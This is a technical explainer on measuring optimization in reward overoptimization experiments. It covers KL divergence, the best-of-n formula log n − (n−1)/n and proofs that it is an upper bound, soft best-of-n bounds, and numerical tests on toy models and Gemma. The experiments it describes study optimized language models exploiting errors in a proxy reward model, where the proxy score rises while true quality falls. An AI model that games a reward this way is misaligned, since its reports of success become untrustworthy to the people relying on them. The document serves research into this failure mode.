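# KL divergence as the measure of optimization in reward overoptimization experiments

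## The experiment and why it needs a measure of distance

Reward overoptimization occurs when optimizing a language model's outputs for a higher score makes them worse past some point. The score comes from a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. Developers use reward models because human judgments are slow and expensive to collect. They train the language model, or select among its outputs, to raise the predicted preference. The prediction is imperfect, and strong optimization favours the responses on which it is wrong. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained summarization models against one reward model at a range of optimization strengths and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but stronger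 optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

Measuring such a curve closely takes so many labels that collecting them from people would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model to supply the labels instead. They treated the score of a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. This score is the gold reward. The model labelled pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They held back a tenth of 100,000 such comparisons for validation and used the rest to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, whose score is the proxy reward. The researchers then optimized a language model against the proxy reward in one of two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses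 to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, leaving the language model unchanged. Reinforcement learning (RL) updates the language model's parameters to make responses with a high proxy reward more probable. With both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

Recent experiments keep this design and change the models. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) average two gold models. In their main RL runs, the gold reward levels off and hardly falls, which they attribute to a penalty that keeps the trained model near its starting point.

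### Candidates for the horizontal axis

The vertical axis of the plot shows the gold reward. The horizontal axis should show how much optimization has taken place, and there are several ways to measure this.

Training steps are the simplest choice for RL, and n is the simplest for best-of-n. Wang and colleagues report their results this way, with the gold reward peaking at step 370 in one RL run and the best-of-n results going up to n = 256. Each scale works well enough within its own method, but we can't tell from them which n corresponds to step 370. The step count also depends on the learning rate and the batch size.

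The proxy reward is available for both methods, and Gao and colleagues suggest it as a possible measure because it is what the methods directly optimize. But its units are specific to one reward model, and its zero point is arbitrary, since adding a constant to every score does not change the model's preferences. Gao and colleagues had to recentre all their reward models and rescale the proxies before they could compare them.

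The fourth candidate compares the language model before and after optimization. Here a language model is a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy before optimization is the reference policy, π_ref, and the optimized policy is π. The usual way to compare them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In a post on Goodhart's law (the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target), OpenAI describes KL as measuring "how much optimization we have done".

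### KL and the nat

KL is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses drawn from the optimized policy:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and optimization has moved probability from A to C.

| Response | π_ref | π | log(π/π_ref) | π × log(π/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.099 | −0.220 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.609 | 0.805 |

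The last column sums to 0.585, which is the KL. The log-ratio of a single response, log(π/π_ref), can be negative, as it is for A, but the average over all responses is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical.

With natural logarithms, KL is measured in nats. The size of a nat is easiest to understand when optimization consists only of filtering, which is the case OpenAI uses to explain the measure. Suppose we sample from the reference policy until a response lands in a subset to which that policy gives total probability w, and keep that response. Each response y in the subset then has probability π_ref(y)/w, so every log-ratio equals log(1/w), and their average, the KL, is −log w. Keeping only response C in the table gives a KL of −log 0.1, or 2.3 nats. Keeping the best half of all responses gives 0.69 nats, and keeping the top 1% gives 4.6. One nat corresponds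 to keeping about 37% of the responses, and each additional nat reduces the remaining fraction by the same factor.

Ten nats therefore correspond to one response in about 22,000. In the settings OpenAI had studied when it wrote the post, RL could reach a KL divergence of roughly this size before the true objective began to fall. One of the policies of Stiennon and colleagues is labeled "KL 250", which on this reading corresponds to less than one response in 10^108. Nobody could produce such a policy by filtering, so at that size −log w is only a way to grasp the number.

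The KL from filtering, −log w, is also the minimum for any policy that always stays inside the subset. A policy reaches that minimum only if it keeps the relative probabilities within the subset unchanged. If it also shifts probability among responses of equal quality, the KL goes up and the reward does not. Gao and colleagues note more generally that some changes to a policy are unrelated to the reward and add KL without changing either the gold or the proxy score. So KL measures how far the policy has moved, but some of that movement may have nothing to do with reward.

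### Direction

KL is not symmetric. For the two policies in the table, KL(π‖π_ref), the usual direction, is 0.585, while KL(π_ref‖π) is 0.498. For the filtered policy that keeps only C, KL(π‖π_ref) is 2.3 nats, but KL(π_ref‖π) is infinite because the reference policy still produces A and B, and the filtered policy gives them zero probability. A filtered policy therefore could not be plotted on an axis that measured KL(π_ref‖π).

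Overoptimization experiments use KL(π‖π_ref), in which the responses come from the optimized policy. Researchers estimate it by generating responses with the trained model, computing the probability of each under both models, and averaging the log-ratios. The names for the two directions vary between authors, so readers need to check which policy comes first in the formula. Lambert, in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, calls KL(π‖π_ref) the reverse KL, while Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, use "reverse" for KL(π_ref‖π).

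### From tokens to responses to prompts

Real responses are far too numerous to list in a table. A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on everything written so far. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The log-ratio of a response is therefore the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, including the special token that ends it. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, build their estimators on this decomposition. Tang and Munos state the matching identity for the KL itself:

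KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π [ Σ_{t=1}^{T} KL(π(·|y_<t) ‖ π_ref(·|y_<t)) ]

Here y_<t is the text before position t, and T is the length of the response, which varies between samples. At each position, the inner KL compares the two models' next-token distributions. The preceding text always comes from the optimized policy, so a change in how the policy begins its responses also changes which later positions are included in the sum.

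"KL" can mean either a sum over the tokens in a response, which grows with the response's length, or a mean over them, which does not. Lambert's sample code sums the token log-ratios over the response. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) defines the KL between policies as an expectation over the states in a trajectory, which, read literally, is an average per position. The choice affects training as well as plots. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) points out that a penalty with a fixed coefficient β on the token sum acts with strength β times the length of the response, and so can push a model toward shorter outputs.

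Plots of per-token KL and whole-response KL can give contradictory pictures of the same run. In one of the settings of Wang and colleagues, responses grew from 218 to 847 tokens over RL training. Suppose, for illustration, that the mean KL per token stayed at 0.05 nats throughout. A per-token plot would be flat, while the KL of a whole response would rise from 10.9 to 42.4 nats. If instead the whole-response KL had stayed at 10.9 nats, the per-token mean would fall from 0.05 to 0.013, and the policy would appear to move back toward its reference. Many reward models favour longer answers, so this kind of growth is common enough that a reader should check which version a plot uses.

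Filtering accepts or rejects whole responses, so only the sum fits the explanation of a nat as filtering. For the same reason, only the sum can go on the same axis as best-of-n. Below, KL means the sum over the whole response unless the text says otherwise.

The KL described so far is for a single prompt, but an experiment uses hundreds or thousands. Researchers compute the KL for each prompt and report the mean, as Amini and colleagues note. In the optimization problem that Aouad and colleagues define, the policy maximizes proxy reward subject to a limit K on the KL averaged over prompts. This limit allows the KL to vary between prompts. A policy that stays at zero on half the prompts and moves 10 nats on the other half has the same average, 5 nats, as one that moves 5 nats on every prompt. In filtering terms, the uneven policy accepts every response on half the prompts and one in 22,000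 on the rest, while the even policy accepts about one in 150 on all of them. There is no reason to expect the two policies to get the same gold reward.

### Why KL became the usual axis

In the LessWrong discussion of Gao et al.'s *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a reader asked why the paper used KL rather than, say, model size or the number of training episodes, and pointed out that KL is not a true distance. One of the researchers replied that they had mostly followed earlier work on RL, that the experiment didn't require a true distance, and that KL puts a hard constraint on how much the logits (the raw scores behind the token probabilities) can change.

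The remark about logits holds only on average. Suppose training makes a response with probability 0.001 ten times as likely and scales all the others down in proportion. The log-ratio of that response is 2.3, but the KL divergence of the whole change is 0.014 nats. The probabilities of rare responses can therefore grow by a large factor while adding little to the KL, provided the responses stay rare.

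A better reason to use KL is that it depends only on the probabilities that two policies give to responses, not on how many parameters a model has or how far training moved them. Two networks with different weights have a KL of zero if they produce the same distribution. Another reason is that KL is defined for any method of optimization, including some that have neither training steps against a proxy nor a best-of-n sample count. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) applies the gold-reward design to methods that learn directly from preference pairs, without a separate proxy model, and estimates the KL by sampling from the trained policy. Aouad and colleagues use best-of-n and also reweight a pool of 8,192 sampled responses per prompt by an exponential function of the proxy reward, computing the KL of the reweighted pool exactly.

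For best-of-n, KL divergence also has a convenient closed-form estimate that requires only n, not model probabilities. Choosing the best of n responses is roughly the same as keeping the top 1/n, which would give a KL divergence of log n nats. The commonly used formula, log n − (n−1)/n, is slightly lower. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows that this formula is an upper bound on the true KL divergence, although many papers had assumed it was exact.

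KL also tends to grow as optimization proceeds, as an axis for the amount of optimization should. For best-of-n, it rises roughly with the logarithm of n. In RL without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that it grew approximately with the square of the number of steps. This growth isn't guaranteed, though. With a strong enough KL penalty, the KL in their runs settled at a fixed value while training continued, so many later steps fall at the same point on the axis. Lambert shows a run on a 7-billion-parameter model, with automatically checked answers instead of a reward model and no KL penalty, in which the KL rises and then fluctuates. When results from such a run are plotted against KL, the curve can double back on itself.

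Most of the scaling laws for overoptimization use the square root of the KL as their variable. Gao and colleagues define d = √KL(π‖π_ref) because KL behaves like a squared distance. Bounds on the reward achievable at a given KL contain the same square root. Selecting the top 1%, at 4.6 nats, gives d = 2.1, and 10 nats give d = 3.2. Quadrupling the KL doubles d. When KL differs across prompts, it matters whether the root is taken before or after averaging. For the policy that moved 10 nats on half its prompts and none on the rest, the root of the average KL is 2.2, while the average of the per-prompt roots is 1.6. Going from KL to d cannot change which policy in a run has the highest gold reward, but it does change where the gold peak falls and how sharp the rise and fall around it appear.

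## Proofs about the KL of best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, the optimized policy is the distribution of the winning responses, so researchers have no second network whose probabilities they could compare with the reference policy's. The KL formula, log n − (n−1)/n, comes from replacing each response with its rank.

### Deriving the formula

For a given prompt, the rank u of a response is the probability that a fresh sample from the reference policy has a lower proxy reward. A response with u = 0.99 has a higher proxy reward than 99% of the reference policy's samples. If no responses tie and no single response has an appreciable probability, the rank of a sample from the reference policy is uniform on [0, 1], so it is below 0.3 with probability 0.3, for example.

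Best-of-n keeps the highest of n such ranks. All n of them fall below u with probability uⁿ, so the winner's rank has density n·u^(n−1). The reference density is 1 everywhere. The log-ratio at rank u is therefore log(n·u^(n−1)), and the KL is the average of this over the winner's rank:

KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log(n·u^(n−1)) du = log n + (n−1) ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log u du

The last integral is the winner's average log u, and integrating by parts gives −1/n. The result is log n − (n−1)/n.

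| n | log n | Best-of-n formula (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.40 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 3.62 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

For large n, the formula gives a KL almost exactly one nat below log n, which is the KL of a filter that keeps only the top 1/n of responses. Best-of-n is less strict than that filter because the winner falls outside the top 1/n about 37% of the time. Its KL matches that of a filter that keeps the top 2.7/n. A filter therefore reaches 10 nats by keeping one response in 22,000, while best-of-n needs an n of about 60,000, the figure OpenAI gives.

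The derivation depends only on the order of the proxy scores, not on the prompt, the language model or the quality of the proxy. Applying any increasing function to the scores, such as doubling them, changes nothing. Stiennon and colleagues count this invariance among the advantages of best-of-n. A researcher can therefore place a best-of-n result on the KL axis before drawing any samples, which is convenient but also a reason for some caution.

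### From a footnote to common use

Stiennon and colleagues give the formula in a footnote to an appendix, without deriving it or stating when it holds. They had run best-of-n with n up to 2,048 and were comparing it with policies trained by PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard RL algorithm). At equal average reward, labelers judged the two kinds of policy about equally good, but the PPO policy had a larger KL from the starting model.

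Hilton and Gao's 2022 post for OpenAI calls the formula "the exact answer" as long as the distribution has no point masses (single outcomes with positive probability). Later papers used the formula without this condition. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) lists six works that treated it as an equality, including the scaling-law paper by Gao and colleagues.

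No language model strictly meets the condition. A finite vocabulary and a length limit allow only finitely many responses, and every response the model can produce is a point mass. The formula is therefore an approximation, and its accuracy depends on how small those masses are.

### A fair coin

Beirami and colleagues show that the formula log n − (n−1)/n can fail badly, using a model with two equally likely outputs, 0 and 1, and a reward that prefers 1. Best-of-n returns 0 only if all n draws are 0, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The exact KL is log 2 − h(1/2ⁿ), where h(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p) is the entropy of a two-way choice.

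| n | Exact KL of the coin | Best-of-n formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.131 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 0.459 | 0.636 |
| 10 | 0.685 | 1.403 |
| 1,000 | 0.693 | 5.909 |

The exact KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.693 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. Once nearly every batch contains a 1, drawing more samples barely changes the policy. The formula keeps growing because it treats ranks between 0.5 and 1 as different, increasingly good responses, but in this model they are all the same response.

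A coin is an extreme case, but the formula eventually overstates the KL for any finite set of responses. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-n returns a given response with probability exactly bⁿ − aⁿ, where b is the probability that a reference sample scores no higher than the response and a is the probability that it scores strictly lower. In the previous section's table, responses A, B and C have reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the proxy prefers C to B and B to A, best-of-10 returns C with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 0.65. The exact KL is 1.24 nats, while the formula gives 1.40. As n grows, the policy approaches one that always returns C, whose KL is log(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats. The formula first exceeds this limit at n = 27.

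In general the ceiling is log(1/ε), where ε is the reference probability of the response with the highest proxy reward.

Ties have a similar effect. Suppose an automatic checker scores each response 1 or 0, and the reference policy passes half the time. Even if the model has billions of possible responses, each very improbable, the KL of best-of-n with ties broken at random is exactly what it would be with only two equally likely responses, one passing and one failing. This is because selection only moves probability from failing responses to passing ones, and doesn't change the proportions within each group. Ties matter less in the usual overoptimization experiment than in one with a pass-or-fail reward, because learned reward models give finely graded scores.

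### The formula as an upper bound

In all of these examples the formula is too high. Beirami and colleagues prove that it can never be too low: for every prompt and every n,

KL(best-of-n ‖ π_ref) ≤ log n − (n−1)/n

The proof assumes finitely many responses and no ties in reward. Since the bound is the same for every prompt, it also holds for the KL averaged over any set of prompts.

The idea of the proof is to lay the responses end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, in increasing order of proxy reward, and give each one a stretch as long as its reference probability. Sampling from the reference policy is then equivalent to drawing a uniform random number and seeing which stretch it lands on, and best-of-n is equivalent to drawing n such numbers and seeing where the largest lands. By the derivation above, the formula gives exactly the KL divergence between the distribution of the largest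 of n numbers and that of a single draw. Going from numbers to responses merges all the positions within a stretch, and by the data processing inequality, merging outcomes can lower a KL divergence but never raise it.

The proof also gives the exact loss for each stretch. For a stretch from a to b, the loss is the probability that the winner lands there, bⁿ − aⁿ, times the KL between the distribution of the winner's position within the stretch and a uniform distribution. The formula equals the true KL plus the sum of these losses. For the coin at n = 2, the losses are 0.048 nats for output 0 and 0.014 nats for output 1, which account for the difference between the formula's value of 0.193 and the true KL of 0.131.

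Mroueh proves the same inequality by translating the ranks into exponential random variables and then applying the data processing inequality directly. This proof does not need a finite set of responses, allows ties if they are broken at random, and extends to divergences other than KL. It also shows that for the formula to be exact, each response must have its own reward, and the reward must have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function under the reference policy, which makes the "no point masses" condition precise. Newer theory cites the result in its corrected form. For instance, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses it as an inequality in a proof that connects best-of-n with KL-constrained RL.

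The formula never understates the KL of best-of-n, so some older conclusions still hold. Plotting best-of-n results with it can shift the apparent gold peak only toward higher KL. Beirami and colleagues point out that the published curves of reward against KL are therefore conservative about best-of-n. Stiennon and colleagues found PPO farther from the starting model than best-of-n, and correcting the formula could only widen that difference.

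### How large the gap can be

An upper bound is of limited use as the axis of a plot unless it is close to the true value. Beirami and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the gap between the formula and the exact KL.

Their first result limits the gap from above:

gap ≤ 2n(n−1) Σ_y π_ref(y)² ≤ 2n(n−1)δ

Here δ is any number at least as large as the probability of the most likely response. The sum in the middle is the probability that two independent draws from the reference policy are identical. Since n draws contain n(n−1)/2 pairs, the middle expression is four times the expected number of identical pairs. If the n draws are almost certainly all different, the formula is almost exact.

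This result guarantees an error below 0.1 nats only if no response is more probable than about 1 in 1,800 at n = 10, 1 in 20 million at n = 1,000, and 1 in 72 billion at n = 60,000. Most long responses are far less probable than any of these limits. But δ is a maximum over all responses to the prompt, so one stock refusal or one-word answer is enough to violate the condition.

The second result gives a lower bound on the gap in terms of ε, the reference probability of the response with the highest proxy reward. When nε is large, the gap is at least about log(nε) − 1. This is log(nε) to leading order, but the 1 becomes negligible only for very large n. Suppose ε is 1%, so that the true KL cannot exceed log 100, or 4.6 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000, which is at least 1.3 too high, and 10.0 nats at n = 60,000.

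The condition on the first result is a problem for experiments that use very large n, because δ is fixed for a given model and prompt while n(n−1) keeps growing. With δ at one in a million, the theorem allows an error of 2.0 nats at n = 1,000, where the formula gives 5.9. At n = 2,000 it allows an error of 8.0, which is more than the formula's own value of 6.6, so the theorem gives no information. To justify the formula at n = 60,000 with this theorem, experimenters would have to show that individual responses are improbable compared with 1/n², not just improbable, and they rarely check this. Hilton and Gao give the absence of point masses as a condition in their post but don't say how small the masses must be for a given n. Beirami and colleagues describe the requirement that n²δ be small as implicit in that derivation.

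The formula can still be accurate when n²δ is large. For a model with a million equally likely responses, adding up the losses for such narrow stretches gives a gap of about (n/1,000,000)²/24. At n = 1,000, the gap is about 0.00000004 nats, while the theorem's bound is 2.0.

In their conclusion, Beirami and colleagues state the condition more loosely, requiring only that n times the probability of the winning response be small. Their theorem does not establish this looser version, but the intermediate steps of its proof nearly do. They imply that the loss on a stretch from a to b is at most 2(n−1)(bⁿ − aⁿ)(b−a)/b. Replacing b − a by δ and summing over all the stretches gives a gap of at most 2nδ for n of 2 or more. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 nats at n = 60,000 with this bound requires that no response be more probable than 1 in 1.2 million. That is still restrictive for prompts with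 short or predictable answers, but far less so than 1 in 72 billion.

The formula's accuracy also depends on how the proxy ranks the probable responses, even though the proxy does not appear in the formula. In the coin example at n = 10, output 1 accounts for 0.716 nats of the gap between the formula and the true KL, and output 0 for only 0.001. The two outputs are equally likely under the reference, but best-of-10 hardly ever returns a 0. At large n, a probable stock reply therefore adds little error if the proxy scores it low, but can add a lot if the proxy scores it high. The replacement estimator that Beirami and colleagues propose accounts for this by using the winner's reference probability as well as n.

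One can avoid the difficulty by sampling until a response reaches a set proxy reward, instead of fixing n. Beirami and colleagues call this procedure rewind-and-repeat. It is equivalent to the filtering in the previous section, so its KL is exactly −log w, where w is the probability that a sample passes, whether or not there are point masses. They prove that if the first success comes on draw M, then 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1) is an unbiased estimate of this KL. The estimate is 0 if the first draw succeeds and 2.83 if the first success comes on the tenth. A single run gives a very noisy estimate, but the average over many runs converges to the true KL, and calculating it doesn't require computing any probabilities.

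### Soft best-of-n

Best-of-n always picks the candidate with the highest reward, even when its lead is tiny. Verdun and colleagues introduced a gentler version in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025). It draws n candidates and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(βr), where r is the candidate's reward and β ≥ 0 sets the strength of selection. At β = 0 the method returns a sample from the reference policy, and as β grows it approaches best-of-n.

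With β fixed and n growing, soft best-of-n approaches the tilted policy, in which each response has probability proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(βr(y)). The tilted policy achieves the highest expected reward possible at its KL from the reference policy. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL from the tilted policy to soft best-of-n shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and that no faster rate holds in general. For rewards between 0 and 1, this KL is at most sinh²(β/2)/n. With 100 candidates, that bound is 0.13 nats at β = 4 but 55 nats at β = 10, so it is useful only for fairly mild selection. An overoptimization plot also requires the KL between soft best-of-n and the reference policy, which can't simply be derived from this bound because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality.

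Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound the distance from the reference policy. If rewards lie between 0 and R,

KL(soft best-of-n ‖ π_ref) ≤ log [ n / (1 + (n−1)·exp(−βR)) ]

The right-hand side corresponds to the most lopsided batch possible, in which one candidate has reward R and all the others have 0. Soft selection cannot raise any response's probability by a larger factor than it raises that candidate's chance of being picked. The bound is correctly 0 at β = 0. As β grows, it approaches log n, which exceeds the ordinary best-of-n formula by (n−1)/n nats, or nearly one nat when n is large. The paper notes this gap. With β fixed and n growing, the bound approaches βR regardless of how the reference policy spreads its probability over good and bad responses.

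The newest result does take the distribution of rewards into account. In *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) prove two upper bounds on the KL of soft best-of-n from the reference policy. Both bounds hold simultaneously, with no limit on the size of the rewards. One is the KL of the tilted policy from the reference policy, so with finitely many candidates, soft best-of-n never moves farther from the reference than the tilted policy it approximates. In the limit of strong selection, this bound becomes log(1/ε), the same upper limit as in the coin example.

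The other bound is an average that researchers can estimate from the reward scores alone. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the selection probabilities of the candidates in one batch, the quantity to average over batches is

Σᵢ λᵢ log(nλᵢ)

It is 0 when all candidates are equally likely to be picked and log n when one is certain to be picked. For example, two candidates with selection probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.37 nats. Phan and colleagues prove that the average is at least as tight as the bound of Aminian and colleagues, and that it exceeds the KL of the tilted policy by less than log 2, for any rewards and any number of candidates. Their numerical search suggests that the largest excess is closer to 0.15 nats.

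They checked the bounds on a toy model with eight outcomes, few enough to compute the exact KL. They kept β and the reward range fixed and moved the high rewards from likely outcomes to rare ones. The tilted policy's KL rose substantially, and the batch average stayed close to the exact KL of soft best-of-n. The bound of Aminian and colleagues did not change. In their simulations, averaging 16 batches was enough for a reliable upper bound, and the average over 64 was very close to the true average.

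Soft best-of-n has no formula like log n − (n−1)/n for its KL, because selection depends on the sizes of the reward differences as well as their order. Doubling every proxy score has the same effect as doubling β, so it changes the KL. Researchers who plot such a policy have to estimate its KL from data. Phan and colleagues also give a lower bound, computed by scoring each selected response against fresh batches of candidates, so that the true KL can be bounded from both sides.

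## Numerical tests of the best-of-n formula

The proofs show that the formula can fail, but they don't show how large its error is for the distributions that language models produce. Beirami and colleagues tested it on small artificial models, where the exact KL can be computed as a short sum, and then on a real language model.

### Artificial models

The simplest tests use a model with L equally likely outcomes, where L is 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, and a reward that ranks them all. The exact KL follows the formula while n is well below L and levels off at its maximum, log L, once n reaches about L.

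The formula is still accurate at n = L, where it is only 0.04 nats too high for all four values of L. The error is 0.15 nats at n = 2L and 1.3 nats at n = 10L. Beyond that, each tenfold increase in n adds another 2.3 nats.

Beirami and colleagues also built two skewed examples. One has five outcomes. The best has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. The table gives the exact KL, calculated from the definitions, for this model and for one with 1,000 equally likely outcomes.

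| n | Best-of-n formula | 1,000 equal outcomes | Five outcomes, the best one rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.61 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 5.87 | 1.82 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 6.91 | 5.67 |
| 100,000 | 10.51 | 6.91 | 9.21 |

In the five-outcome example, as n grows, best-of-n soon selects the second-best outcome almost every time. That outcome has a probability of about a quarter, so the KL stays near log 4, or 1.39 nats. The KL rises again once n is large enough for most batches to include the rare best outcome. The other skewed example has 200 outcomes, and the top three have probabilities of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Its KL rises in steps, including at around n = 1,000 and n = 100,000.

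These steps distort a plot more than a constant error would. Between n = 10 and n = 1,000, the KL given by the formula rises by 4.5 nats, while the five-outcome policy's actual KL rises by only 0.65. Between n = 1,000 and n = 100,000, the formula's value rises by 4.6 nats and the actual KL by 7.4, so the error shrinks from 4.1 nats to 1.3. No language model has only five possible outcomes, but a prompt could behave this way if the model nearly always gives one of a few stock replies and very occasionally writes something that the proxy scores far higher.

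### Gemma on hand-picked prompts

Beirami and colleagues ran the language-model tests on the instruction-tuned, 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, sampling at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They used four prompts from the Alpaca instruction dataset, with instructions to name the capital of France, turn "It is going to rain tomorrow" into a yes/no question, describe what a computer motherboard does, and give three tips for staying healthy. The two rewards were the response's log-likelihood under Gemma and its negative length, which favours short answers.

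On the two prompts with the most predictable answers, one of which asked for the capital of France, the formula was already a loose upper bound near n = 20. In a hypothetical case where a model gives one answer 90% of the time and the reward prefers that answer, the KL could never exceed 0.11 nats, but the formula would give 2.05 at n = 20. The limit is much higher for an open-ended prompt, such as one asking for a paragraph about motherboards, because any particular response is extremely improbable.

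Summing over all of Gemma's possible responses is infeasible, so these tests use a tighter upper bound on the KL for comparison. The bound requires the reference probability of the highest-reward response, which the researchers estimated from 100 samples. With log-likelihood as the reward, the bound remains valid because the most probable response in the sample cannot be more probable than the most probable response overall, and underestimating this probability only loosens the bound. With negative length, the sample may miss a shorter and much rarer response, so the estimated probability can be too high and the bound may not hold. Negative length also produces many ties, which the bound does not account for and which lower the true KL further.

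Both rewards are also difficult tests for the formula because they tend to favour probable responses. Log-likelihood picks the most probable response by definition, and short responses tend to be more probable than long ones. Learned reward models often favour longer answers, so the formula would probably be more accurate with them on the same prompts. A proxy that favours a stock refusal would be an exception.

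Another set of tests uses translation into German and French, with the same contrast as before. One source text, "I want to buy bread", has very few good translations, while the other, the paper's own abstract, has an enormous number.

Beirami and colleagues describe the skewed models and the Alpaca prompts as "cherry picked". The tests therefore show that a large gap can occur with a real model at small n, but they do not measure how often it occurs in a typical set of prompts.

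### An estimator that uses the winner's probability

The replacement that Beirami and colleagues propose needs n and one more number, the probability ε that the reference policy gives to the selected response. The estimate is

d_n(ε) = (1−ε)ⁿ · [log n + (n−1)·log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + (1 − (1−ε)ⁿ) · log[(1 − (1−ε)ⁿ)/ε]

The estimator is derived by laying responses end to end in order of proxy reward. It treats the winner as the best possible response, occupying the top stretch of length ε, and treats the rest of the line as infinitely finely divided. The first term is the formula's contribution from the rest of the line, and the second is the exact contribution of the top stretch. When ε is much smaller than 1/n, the estimate reduces to the ordinary formula. When nε is large, it is close to log(1/ε).

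In the earlier model, responses A, B and C have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and increasing reward. With n = 10, if C wins, ε = 0.1 and (1−ε)ⁿ = 0.3487. The first term is then 0.3487 × (2.3026 − 0.9482 − 0.9) = 0.158 and the second is 0.6513 × log 6.513 = 1.220, so the estimate is 1.38 nats. The estimate is 1.09 if B wins and 0.51 in the rare batches where A wins. The average of these estimates, weighted by how often each response wins, is 1.28. The exact KL is 1.24, and the best-of-n formula gives 1.40.

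Beirami and colleagues prove that a single estimate is never negative and never exceeds the formula. A single estimate can fall below the true KL, as it does here when A or B wins, but they conjecture that the average never does. The conjecture held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases, but they offer no proof. They do prove that a simpler quantity, the average of log[(1 − (1−ε)ⁿ)/ε] over winning responses, is an upper bound on the true KL. This bound is nearly one nat too high when all responses are improbable, so an experimenter who needs a guarantee can take the smaller of the bound and the formula. For the five-outcome model at n = 1,000, this gives 1.91 nats, against a true KL of 1.82.

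Noise is a bigger practical problem than bias. In that five-outcome model at n = 1,000, about 90% of batches don't contain the rare best outcome and give an estimate of 1.39, while the other 10% do and give 5.91. The average is right to two decimals, but an experimenter who runs ten batches has a 37% chance of getting 1.39 from all of them. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 nats takes about 176 batches, or 176,000 samples.

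The paper underestimates how many batches are needed. It bounds the standard deviation of one estimate by log n and concludes that a number of batches proportional to log n · log(1/δ) brings the standard deviation of the average below δ. But averaging M batches divides the standard deviation only by √M, so the bound requires (log n/δ)² batches, or about 4,800 for δ = 0.1 at n = 1,000. Each estimate lies between 0 and 5.91 at that n, so its standard deviation is at most 2.95, which reduces the requirement to about 870. That is still a lot for one prompt, but it is manageable for an average over prompts, because one winner from each of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts gives a standard error below 0.1 nats.

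### Sampling until a threshold is met

Rewind-and-repeat fixes a proxy reward to reach instead of fixing n. Its KL is −log w, where w is again the chance that one draw passes. This KL does have an unbiased estimate, the harmonic sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, where k is the number of failed tries.

The proof can be very short. The term 1/j enters the sum only if the first j draws all fail, which has probability (1−w)^j. The average of the estimate is therefore

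Σ_{j≥1} (1−w)^j / j = −log w

which is the standard series for the logarithm. The noise is also limited. The standard deviation of one run never exceeds π/√6, or 1.28 nats, however strict the threshold, so 165 runs always bring the standard error down to 0.1. What grows with strictness is the cost of a run, which takes 1/w draws on average.

This works because the KL depends only on w, and the number of failures gives information about w. The KL of best-of-n depends on how probability is divided among all the responses near the top of the ranking, and n gives no information about that because it is fixed in advance. Threshold sampling can take a very long time on a prompt where almost no responses pass. If an experimenter caps the number of draws and treats capped runs as complete, the estimate will be too low.

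### The gap on real overoptimization prompts

No published overoptimization experiment appears to have measured the gap on its own prompts. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple came closest in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026). They ran best-of-n with n up to 10,000 on summaries of Reddit posts and on BeaverTails, a set of prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. They computed the KL with the estimator of Beirami and colleagues but did not report how far it fell below the formula. The comparison would have been informative because a gap is likely for short summaries and stock refusals.

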